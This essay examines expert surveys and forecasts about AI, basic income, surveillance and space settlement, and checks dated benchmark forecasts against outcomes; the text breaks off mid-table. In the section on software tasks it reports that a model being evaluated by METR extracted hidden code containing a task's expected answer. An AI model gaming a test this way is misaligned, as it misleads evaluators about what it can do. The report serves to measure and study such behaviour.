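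Politicians' opinions matter more directly for a basic income than for a technical milestone, because politicians have to pass the law. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 58% of local officials disagreed that a basic income would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. It was the only AI policy on the list that a majority opposed. It also divided the parties the most, with an estimated gap of about 1.7 points between Democrats and Republicans on a five-point scale. Local officials can't introduce a national basic income, but if national politicians are similarly divided, its chances could change a lot after a single election.

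### Space settlement

No expert survey seems to have included a question on the date or probability of a permanent settlement beyond Earth. Space comes up only in passing in the studies above. According to a summary of the economists' survey by Karger and colleagues, some respondents with high growth forecasts wondered whether economic expansion into space would count towards US output. The Elon canvass includes the idea that asteroid mining could help make materials abundant. The Millennium Project's story for 2050 mentions organisms adapted to Mars, but no people living there.

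ESPAI offers some indirect evidence. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that global technological progress would be dramatically faster after HLMI arrives. The median answer was 20% for two years after HLMI and 80% for thirty years after. ESPAI's combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives a roughly 40% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and technological progress becomes dramatically faster within thirty years of its arrival.

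This calculation is crude, since it combines averages from separate questions, and it is very little help in forecasting settlements. If a settlement always followed such an acceleration, that route alone would give it a 40% chance by the late 2070s, but the route would add nothing if nobody wanted to pay for one. AI researchers have no special knowledge of which is closer to the truth. It would be better to ask engineers who work on life support and officials who set space budgets, although they may know less about HLMI.

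Survey questions about space settlement would need to define "settlement" carefully. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously since 2000, so "people will live in space permanently" is arguably already true, even though nobody has moved there for good. A stricter definition might require a base on the Moon or Mars with rotating crews, a town where people raise children, or a population that could survive without supply ships. A self-sufficient town is much harder to build than a base, so two experts with identical beliefs could give dates many decades apart if they had different stages in mind.

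### Studies that cover several changes

Experts do not seem to have ranked human-level machines, mass surveillance, a basic income and space settlement together in any published study. A few studies cover two of the four.

Hatz and colleagues asked the same officials about surveillance and a basic income, and found that 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 58% opposed a basic income. More surveillance may well be likelier than a basic income, but these figures don't show this, because the officials gave a forecast about surveillance and only an opinion of a basic income. An official who thought a basic income was both harmful and inevitable would be among the 58%.

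The Elon canvass comes a little closer to a comparison. Rainie and Anderson asked how likely it was that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 45% of the experts said this was very or somewhat likely, while 49% said it was unlikely. A larger share, 79%, expected AI to be bad for privacy by the same year. This ranks the two changes by how many experts expected each, and ranking them by average probability could give a different order. The changes also differ greatly in scale, since AI could harm privacy on balance without changing society much, whereas a scientific consensus that AGI had been achieved would be a historic event.

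Timing can affect ratings of concern, too. Two of ESPAI's eleven scenarios involved the near-complete automation of labor. In one, most people become economically powerless, which is the problem a basic income is meant to help with. In the other, they struggle to find meaning in their lives. These scenarios ranked ninth and last by the share of "extreme" answers. But the question covered only the next thirty years, and the same survey's date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is 2116. Some respondents may have given mass unemployment a low rating because they expected it later, even if they considered it a terrible prospect.

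LEAP's panelists regularly forecast dated events, so it would be well suited to comparing all four changes. One of its early waves covered adoption and social effects, but the published highlights from the early waves are about subjects such as AI at work, electricity use and AI companionship.

### Defining a change precisely enough to date it

Surveillance increases gradually, so forecasters can only date it if someone chooses a threshold. Researchers could ask, for example, when the police in a named country will be able to identify at least half of all adults from live camera footage. That question is clear, but the choice of half is arbitrary, and governments that spy on their citizens have little reason to publish accurate figures.

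Surveys can also fix the year and ask for the amount, so that respondents don't have to decide what counts as "widespread". Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. The median economist expected it to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050. The same approach would suit surveillance if someone could measure it reliably every year.

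A basic income has many borderline cases, even though it seems easier to define because a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. Some pilot projects were already running when Daheim and Wintermann wrote in 2016. A pilot usually pays a limited number of people for a set time, so it isn't universal, but a respondent who reads only "a basic income" might count it. In the Millennium Project's story, Finland first pays half of what people need to stay out of poverty, and Switzerland uses a tax to take the money back from people who don't need it. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether either scheme qualifies. Karger and colleagues reduced the problem by naming an amount, and told respondents that a panel of economists would judge whether a similar policy was close enough.

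Social changes can also be reversed, whereas engineers who learn how to build a machine that can do every task are unlikely to forget. A new government can repeal a basic income or shut down a surveillance system, and settlers can go home. So "will have happened by 2050" and "will exist in 2050" are different questions. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a country adopts a basic income by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it has abolished it by then. The answer to the first question is 40% and the answer to the second is 30%.

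The rule that a cumulative probability curve never falls applies only to questions about whether something will happen by a given date. The probability that a basic income is in force on a given date could rise until 2040 and then fall without contradiction. The two Metaculus questions differ in this way: one asks whether a country will "enact" a basic income, and the other asks whether there will "be" one.

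The next table puts the main results for the three changes side by side:

| Change | Who answered | What they judged | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Concern about authoritarian control through AI | Next 30 years from 2023 | 73% substantial or extreme |
| Surveillance | US local officials (Hatz and colleagues) | Direction of AI's effect in their community | 2025–2050 | 83% increase |
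| Surveillance | Technology experts (Rainie and Anderson) | Whether AI will be good or bad for privacy | By 2040 | 79% more negative |
| Basic income | Economists (Karger and colleagues) | Probability that the US adopts $1,000 a month | By the end of 2026 | Median below 1% |
| Basic income | Website forecasters (Metaculus) | Probability that one of 30 countries enacts it | Before 2030 | 5% |
| Basic income | Website forecasters (Metaculus) | Probability that it exists | Five years after AGI | 25% |
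| Basic income | Delphi participants (Daheim and Wintermann) | How necessary it is | Up to 2050 | Just under 60% at least very important |
| Basic income | US local officials (Hatz and colleagues) | Whether it would benefit the US | 2025–2050 | 58% disagree |
| Space settlement | No expert survey | | | |

The values in the last column can't be meaningfully ranked, even though surveillance has the highest, because only three of the rows contain probabilities, and all three are about a basic income. Those three can't be combined into one curve either, because they come from different questions. The figure below 1% is about one country, the 5% is about thirty countries, and the 25% is about a world that already has AGI.

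A new survey could ask one group of experts for the probability of each of the four changes by the same deadline. That would solve most of these problems, but the researchers would still have to decide what counts as each change, and their definitions could determine the ranking. If any new police use of facial recognition counted as mass surveillance, surveillance would almost certainly come first. If mass surveillance meant that most of the world's governments tracked every resident all the time, it might come after a basic income, and possibly after a small base on Mars.

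## Questions that replace dates with scenarios, scales or growth

The date experts give for a change depends on how much progress they think it needs and how fast they expect progress to be. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Future Timeline, in Econ Growth Units*, points out that the second factor can outweigh the first. People who expect progress to speed up a lot, but aren't sure when, will give similar dates for very different events, because most of those events would follow soon after the speed-up.

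ESPAI's answers suggest that many AI researchers do expect progress to speed up after machines match humans.

### How a speed-up bunches dates

Suppose three changes need 10, 30 and 60 more years of progress at today's pace, and progress becomes 20 times faster in 2040. Counting from 2026, 14 years of progress happen before the speed-up. The first change arrives in 2036. The second needs another 16 years of progress after 2040, which take less than ten months, so it arrives in late 2040. The third needs another 46 years of progress, which take 2.3 years, so it arrives in 2042. The last two changes would have been 30 years apart at today's pace, but they arrive about 18 months apart.

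| Progress needed at today's pace | No speed-up | Speed-up from 2040 | Speed-up from 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2036 | 2036 | 2036 |
| 30 years | 2056 | Late 2040 | 2056 |
| 60 years | 2086 | 2042 | 2061 |

The changes still come in the right order, but many people give round dates, so someone with these beliefs might well answer "2040" for both of the last two changes.

Dates can also misrepresent who disagrees with whom. Suppose Ann and Ben both think the third change needs 60 years of progress, but Ann expects the speed-up in 2040 and Ben expects it in 2060. Carla also expects it in 2040 but thinks the change needs 120 years of progress. Ann's date for the change is then 2042, Ben's is 2061 and Carla's is 2045. Ann and Carla seem to agree, although Carla thinks the change needs twice as much progress. Ann and Ben seem to be 19 years apart, but they disagree only about when the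 speed-up will come.

### Economic growth as a clock

Hanson proposes measuring the future in economic growth instead of years. By the estimates in the post, the world economy grew about tenfold between each of these dates and the next: 3700 BC, 800 BC, 1700, 1895, 1966 and 2018. The first tenfold growth took 2,900 years and the last took 52. If technology keeps pace with the economy, a forecast such as "when the economy is 1,000 times larger" depends much less on when growth speeds up than a date does.

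In July 2020 Hanson ran 20 Twitter polls, each asking how much more the world economy would grow before a given event first happened. Voters gave their median guess by choosing one of four answers: less than 100-fold, 100-fold to 10,000-fold, 10,000-fold to a million-fold, or more than a million-fold or never. Each poll drew 95 to 175 votes. The voters were whoever saw the poll, not selected experts, and may have differed from poll to poll.

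Hanson then fitted a lognormal curve to each set of answers, plus a chance that the event never happens. (A lognormal is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the amount of growth.) These are some of the fitted chances of "never":

| Event | Never happens |
|---|---|
| AI earns nine times as much as humans | 6% |
| A colony at another star | 11% |
| The off-Earth economy overtakes Earth's | 13% |
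| Authorities monitor over 90% of spoken and written words | 24% |

These polls come closer than any of the expert surveys to covering AI, surveillance and space in one format, though they left out basic income. In their figures, which are less reliable than they look, AI that earns more than humans is the most likely to happen eventually, and near-total monitoring is the least likely.

Voters could not choose "never" on its own, so the fitted curve determined how much of the last answer counted as "never". If the four answers got 30%, 30%, 15% and 25% of the votes, the best-fitting curve would put 3% of the votes above a million-fold and leave 22% for "never". A curve with a longer tail would give a smaller chance of "never". The votes can't be used to tell which curve is right, because four percentages that add up to 100% contain only three independent numbers, and the model has three adjustable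 numbers.

The fitted chances aren't really probabilities either, because Hanson asked for median guesses. A voter who saw a 40% chance that an event would never happen should still have chosen a finite amount of growth. If all voters thought that way, the correct result for "never" would be 0%. The 24% for monitoring is closer to the share of voters who put the chance of it never happening above 50%.

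The polls also provide very little information about the near future. At the average growth rate from 1966 to 2018, the economy will be 100 times larger in 2122, so the lowest answer, "less than 100-fold", covered everything from the next year to the next century. Hanson complains that one fitted median, 21 years until less than 10% of human protein comes from animals, is "way too short". That figure came from a curve fitted to the votes, because voters who expected the change within the century could only choose "less than 100-fold".

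Four of the events bunched together even on the growth scale, with median growth factors between 670 and 1,350. They were the first ems (Hanson's word for software copies of human brains), the revival of frozen humans, AI that earns nine times as much as humans, and AI that earns nine times as much as humans and ems combined. Hanson finds the bunching implausible because competing with ems should be much harder for AI than competing with humans. The wide answer options may partly explain it. On a multiplying scale, the middle of the option from 100 to 10,000 is 1,000, so any event for which most voters chose that option would get a median in this region.

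Hanson mainly objects that the probabilities given to "never" are too high, especially for things that people could simply choose to do. If every era has some chance of choosing near-total monitoring, one of them will almost certainly do so eventually. For example, if each generation has a 5% chance, the chance that 40 generations in a row decline is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, and for 100 generations it is 0.6%.

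As Hanson acknowledges, this argument fails if the chance falls fast enough. If the 5% halved with each generation, the chance of "never" would stay at about 90%. A stable political order that protects privacy, or technology that makes conversations impossible to intercept, might make the chance fall that quickly. Still, the argument shows that 24% is a much stronger claim than it sounds, because it covers all of the future and not just the next few centuries.

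Hanson suggests letting people choose "never" directly, offering larger growth factors, and asking separate questions about the chance of reaching those factors and the timing. The last idea resembles LEAP's two-part question about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Voters in the polls were told to assume that growth continues. That assumption excludes every future in which the economy collapses or levels off first, so the 6% for AI earnings doesn't include the chance that a catastrophe ends the research.

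The assumption is also hard to believe over long periods. Hanson argues that growth can't stay exponential forever, because nothing travels faster than light and a given volume of space holds a limited number of atoms. At the rate used in the polls, the economy would be more than 10¹⁹ times larger after a thousand years. One poll asked when growth would slow down, and 22% chose "never". Hanson calls that crazy, but these voters had just been told to assume more growth and may have been following the instruction.

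Converting the answers into dates requires a growth forecast, which brings back the problem the growth scale was meant to avoid. At Hanson's rate of about 4.5% a year, the economy takes 104 years to grow 100-fold, while at 3% it takes 156. If Hanson's rate stays constant, the four bunched events have median dates between 2165 and 2181, but with the hypothetical speed-up from 2040, the economy would reach the same growth factors in 2046 and 2047. So the polls don't necessarily conflict with surveys whose respondents expect human-level machines around the middle of this century.

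### Plausibility ratings without a deadline

Some researchers want a set of futures worth preparing for, and don't need a forecast. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of the transition and the degree of international competition. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, 47 in all by the authors' count, and these can combine in about 15 million ways. Seventy-nine people rated how likely each condition was, and 42 rated its impact.

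The questionnaire mentioned the period from 2030 to 2100 for orientation, but asked people to judge plausibility regardless of the date. It also told them to assume that AI could become radically transformative this century, and that no catastrophe would interrupt its development. These are some of the average ratings, out of 100:

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| High-level AI in under 20 years | 42 | 78 |
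| High-level AI in 20–40 years | 66 | 59 |
| High-level AI in over 40 years | 43 | 34 |
| A very fast leap in AI capabilities | 45 | 88 |
| An AI arms race | 67 | 86 |
| International cooperation on AI | 37 | 13 |

The main benefit of the format is that it separates likelihood from impact. Respondents gave a very fast leap the highest impact of all the conditions but only a middling likelihood. ESPAI asked how much concern each scenario deserved, so a high rating could have reflected either likelihood or impact. Planners can reasonably prepare for an unlikely leap if it would do enough damage.

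However, the likelihood ratings can't be read as probabilities. High-level AI can arrive in only one of the three periods, so the probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but the ratings add up to 151. Kilian and colleagues had told people to judge each condition independently, and some participants worried that the conditions overlapped or depended on one another. The questionnaire also defined the rating one step below "very likely" inconsistently, as 60–80% in one part and 61–90% in another.

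Kilian and colleagues then compounded the problem by pairing the conditions to build scenarios and averaging their ratings. A very fast leap was rated 45, and the development of advanced AI in the United States or Europe was rated 78. Their average is 61.5, which makes a very fast leap in one of those places look more likely than a very fast leap anywhere. Averaging thus reproduces the conjunction error that people make. Averages may be good enough for sorting scenarios into broad groups, but they can't show which combination is most likely.

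Kilian and colleagues surveyed risk analysts and staff at leading AI companies, but they also recruited through AI safety forums and let respondents rate their own expertise. Ratings varied much more among those who reported only basic knowledge. Only 42 people rated impact, partly because many experts found those questions too speculative.

Although Kilian and colleagues say they didn't aim to predict a particular path, they interpret the timeline ratings as a sign that expectations of powerful AI had risen since earlier surveys. The ratings can't support this, because the earlier surveys had different respondents, who gave probabilities or dates instead of ratings. The ratings do show that these respondents found 20–40 years more plausible than either alternative. That result comes from the one dimension about time, so Kilian and colleagues also ended up asking about dates.

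### LEAP's impact scale

LEAP asks panelists to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 (a "technology of the millennium"), and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panelists divide 100% among the levels that AI might reach.

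They first answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for the second round:

| Level by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture within 14 years. In 2025 they had given 32%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

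It is better to compare only the people who answered both times, because a change in who took part can't affect the result. The experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that surveying the same people repeatedly could help separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP's answers seem to contain plenty of both. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part twice, 15% (about 40 people) raised their average by more than a full level, while 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a full level. That difference could easily be due to chance. The overall rise must have come largely from smaller changes.

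The averages are also hard to interpret because the steps on the scale have no fixed size. A rise of 0.20 could mean that a typical expert moved 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8, or under 7 points from level 7 to level 10. The second shift is much more dramatic because level 10 means that AI will matter as much as the rise of humans.

The institute also publishes the probabilities for each level, which are useful when a forecaster is unsure whether a speed-up will come before 2040. That forecaster might give 70% to level 7 and 30% to level 10. A reader who saw only the average, 7.9, would think the forecaster expected something like electricity, which the forecaster considers impossible. A single date would also hide the split.

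The scale measures the size of AI's impact but not its direction or cause. A surveillance state could put AI at level 8, and so could a boom that pays for a basic income, so a forecast of level 8 doesn't show which is more likely. In a separate question about the next 20 years in the United States, 57.5% of experts expected a positive impact overall, compared with 42% of the public. Someone will also have to judge in 2040 whether AI resembles electricity more than agriculture, and reasonable people could disagree about that even if they agreed on all the facts.

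### Scenarios for 2030 and the disputed 23%

LEAP's first survey also described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do nearly all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robots can work in any American home without guidance. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. The scenarios describe what AI can do at a reasonable price, whether or not anyone uses it.

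Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP's panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. The first version of the report, released on November 10, 2025, said instead that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" that the world will most closely match the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An essay by the blogger titotal, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. In an example adapted from the essay, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will recognize it. If it isn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is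 then:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores answers by squared error, which rewards predicting the average, so this forecaster should answer 36%. Scoring by absolute error would reward answering 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. An answer of 23% is not the best under either rule.

The calculation also works backwards. With the same view of the panel, a forecaster who answers 23% must give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Another forecaster might expect a cautious panel, in which 60% would choose "rapid" if it happened and nobody would otherwise. For that forecaster, the same answer implies a 38% chance. The published average is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

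Panelists may also have misread the question. It ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't restate the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel, who had cited the 23% in an argument with Bouchard, later admitted misreading it as the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The institute had dropped another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people misunderstood it.

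**The institute's replies.** By December 2 the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that votes can be counted even though people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a panelist who will always answer "rapid" can still make a useful prediction of what everyone else will say. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 doesn't invalidate them.

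Forecasts of the panel's vote can be scored, which is a good reason to ask for them but doesn't justify asking for nothing else. A forecaster who expects a 50% vote for "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that everyone would recognize it, or may think that the panel will vote more or less at random. Titotal proposes asking for the probability of each scenario, the probability that each will win the most votes, and how many panelists would choose the right scenario if it happened. Most readers want the scenario probabilities, which are the only one of these answers that couldn't be scored.

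Karger and colleagues asked a clearer version of the question in their survey of economists: what is the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice? Economists gave rapid progress 14% on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. It makes sense that these figures are below LEAP's 23%, since a scenario can be certain to get a minority of the votes but unlikely to get the most. But the wording can't be the only cause of the difference. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the economists' survey in February 2026, and its median expert gave rapid progress 20%, twice as much as the median expert in the original sample.

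Bouchard also objects that the scenarios may anchor respondents, which would be a problem even if the institute had asked for probabilities. The "slow" scenario was the least progress on offer, yet Bouchard considers it extremely ambitious, with well under a 0.1% chance of coming true by the end of 2030. One piece of evidence that it is ambitious is that Metaculus, whose forecasters tend to expect rapid progress, put the arrival of a reliable household robot in mid-2032. When a survey presents so much progress as the minimum, people may raise their idea of what is normal.

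A report author replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. The software part of that scenario does look modest now, since Anthropic's Mythos preview could already do most three-hour tasks more than four years before the deadline. Bouchard's criticism applies better to the household robots.

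Another commenter, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that panelists can't have found the slow scenario wildly ambitious, because they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that even a result of 95% could have meant that people saw through the framing, and he seems right that the results can't settle whether it affected them. To find out, the institute would need to give half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If that scenario got many votes, the original question gave panelists no way to express a common view, although people also tend to give some weight to any option they see.

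### Scenarios as conditions

Scenarios are more useful when a survey asks what would follow from them. Suppose two economists both forecast annual growth of 3%. One gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expects 7% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it an 80% chance and expects 3.25% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. A question about growth alone would get the same answer from both, even though they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is and how much it would raise growth.

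Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking separate questions. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% if AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The median AI expert expected 3% and 5.3%. The gap between the groups grows from half a percentage point to nearly two when both assume the same rapid AI progress.

The same method would deal with Hanson's problem. Researchers could ask when progress will speed up, and then how long after that each change will come. In the invented example, the answers for the last two changes would be about 10 months and 28 months, a difference that is lost when forecasters give round dates.

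### Choosing a format for each change

Each alternative solves one problem with dates and creates others:

| Format | Advantage over a date | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor | Separates difficulty from the speed of progress | Needs a growth forecast before anyone can plan with it |
| Plausibility rating | Suits changes that nobody can date | Has no deadline, so it can hardly be wrong |
| Impact scale for a set year | Covers society as a whole | Doesn't identify what changed |
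| Best-matching scenario | Describes many abilities together | Depends on which scenarios are on the list |
| Forecast within a scenario | Separates AI's progress from its effects | Needs the scenario's probability as well |

A date has the practical advantage that people can check it when the year arrives, which for a forecast of "by 2035" is nine years from now. People can also check a growth factor, but at recent rates a forecast of 1,000-fold growth would take about 156 years to test.

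Economic growth is probably a good substitute for dates in forecasts of human-level machines and large space settlements, since both need a great deal of technology and money. It suits forecasts of surveillance less well because, although computing power and cheap cameras may follow growth, laws, courts and changes of government do not.

For forecasting a basic income, dates are clearly better than growth factors. Suppose a country needs two elections, or eight years, to pass and introduce one. At the growth rate in Hanson's polls, the world economy would grow by a factor of 1.4 in that time. If growth ran 20 times faster, it would grow by a factor of about 1,200. An expert who was certain about the eight years, but not about when growth would speed up, could give a precise date but could only guess at the growth factor.

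## How dated forecasts have turned out

Some dated forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines. Most covered only a year or two and concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing AI models. Experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. Far fewer results are available for forecasts of social change, and they show that experts underestimated some changes and overestimated others.

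### Scoring a probability

Researchers often grade a probability with the Brier score. They count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the probability, and square the difference:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who says there is a 70% chance of an event scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

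Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected score to 0.30, because the forecaster would score 1 if the event didn't happen.

The website AI Digest ran a survey of forecasts for 2025, in which 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared their median answers with the results. Some questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of how dangerous its models were:

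| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than a forecast of 50% on every question would have earned. But three questions are far too few to judge the forecasts by. If the median forecast on the weapons question had been 50%, the average would have been 0.18. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

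A single early or late event is even weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who gives 20 unrelated events a 10% chance each should expect two of them to happen, and has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. A critic who mentions only one such event can make an excellent forecaster seem unreliable.

The absence of an event can be just as uninformative. In the 2016 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. HLMI didn't arrive, so that forecast scores 0.01, while a forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, although the forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

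### Benchmark scores

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which summarizes a September 2025 paper. The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts).

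LEAP's panel made a similar mistake in late 2025 when it forecast how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The apparent error of five years is based on a set of only 15 problems, as a commenter noted under the Forecasting Research Institute's post. A score of 33% therefore means five problems, and 14% means about two. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, although no single model had solved more than one. The experts were still clearly too cautious, but a few lucky solutions could account for much of the gap.

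The people who took AI Digest's survey did better. These are their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
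| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The result of 1.13 comes from one model's scores on five of the seven tasks, so the near-perfect match is partly luck.

About two thirds of the forecasters answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. A rise to 40% in a year was much easier to predict from 24% than from 2%.

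The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Benchmark forecasts depend partly on which results forecasters expect companies to report, and some had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. They answered questions about different benchmarks from the experts in the institute's studies, so comparing the two groups' results can't establish whether enthusiasts forecast better than experts. Within AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant.

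### Software tasks and the limits of measurement

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. A task's length is the time human experts need for it, not the time the model takes. METR estimates this length for each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the length at which that chance is 80%.

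In April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the experts'.

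The experts seem to have assumed an outdated rate of growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and December 31 means doubling about every 216 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the historical doubling time at about 210 days, but the doubling time in 2025 at only 135. At the faster rate, the record would have reached about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. (Greenblatt's figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends for both.)

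By the fall, even 5.6 hours was probably low. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites an estimate, calculated from other benchmarks, of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. The experts' 3.4 hours would be too low even if that estimate were seven times too high.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, which came out that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes.

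The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra overcorrected toward slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model would be 24 hours at the end of the year. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. With ten months left in the year, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and replaced it with a guess of over 100 hours.

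METR may never be able to determine which of Cotra's two forecasts was closer. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Cheating makes the problem worse. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) caught the model extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer to a task. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Cotra's first forecast was too high by the standard rule and far too low by the other. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

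A longer forecast can look right on one measure and wrong on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and then improving very quickly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's graph showed four hours by the end of that year, which put actual progress far behind the scenario on this measure.

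By November 2026, Mowshowitz thought reality was several months ahead of the scenario (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). That judgment relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the finding.

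Twelve days later, Naam argued that *AI 2027* had overstated the length of tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Naam used data from OpenAI's and Google's everyday work, where the 80% horizon is roughly 9 to 12 minutes. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messy ones. But LEAP's panelists were forecasting METR's benchmark, so the workplace data can't show that their forecasts were too high. The data do show why a correct benchmark forecast might be a poor guide to what happens in workplaces.

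### Has AI met the surveys' milestones?

The ESPAI questions about narrow achievements come with detailed conditions. An achievement is "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Here are four of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, with the years that Grace and colleagues report:

| Task | When the combined forecast reached 50% | Has AI done it? |
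|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments | By 2028 | Almost certainly |
| Fine-tune an open language model so that it improves on a benchmark | By 2028 | Almost certainly |
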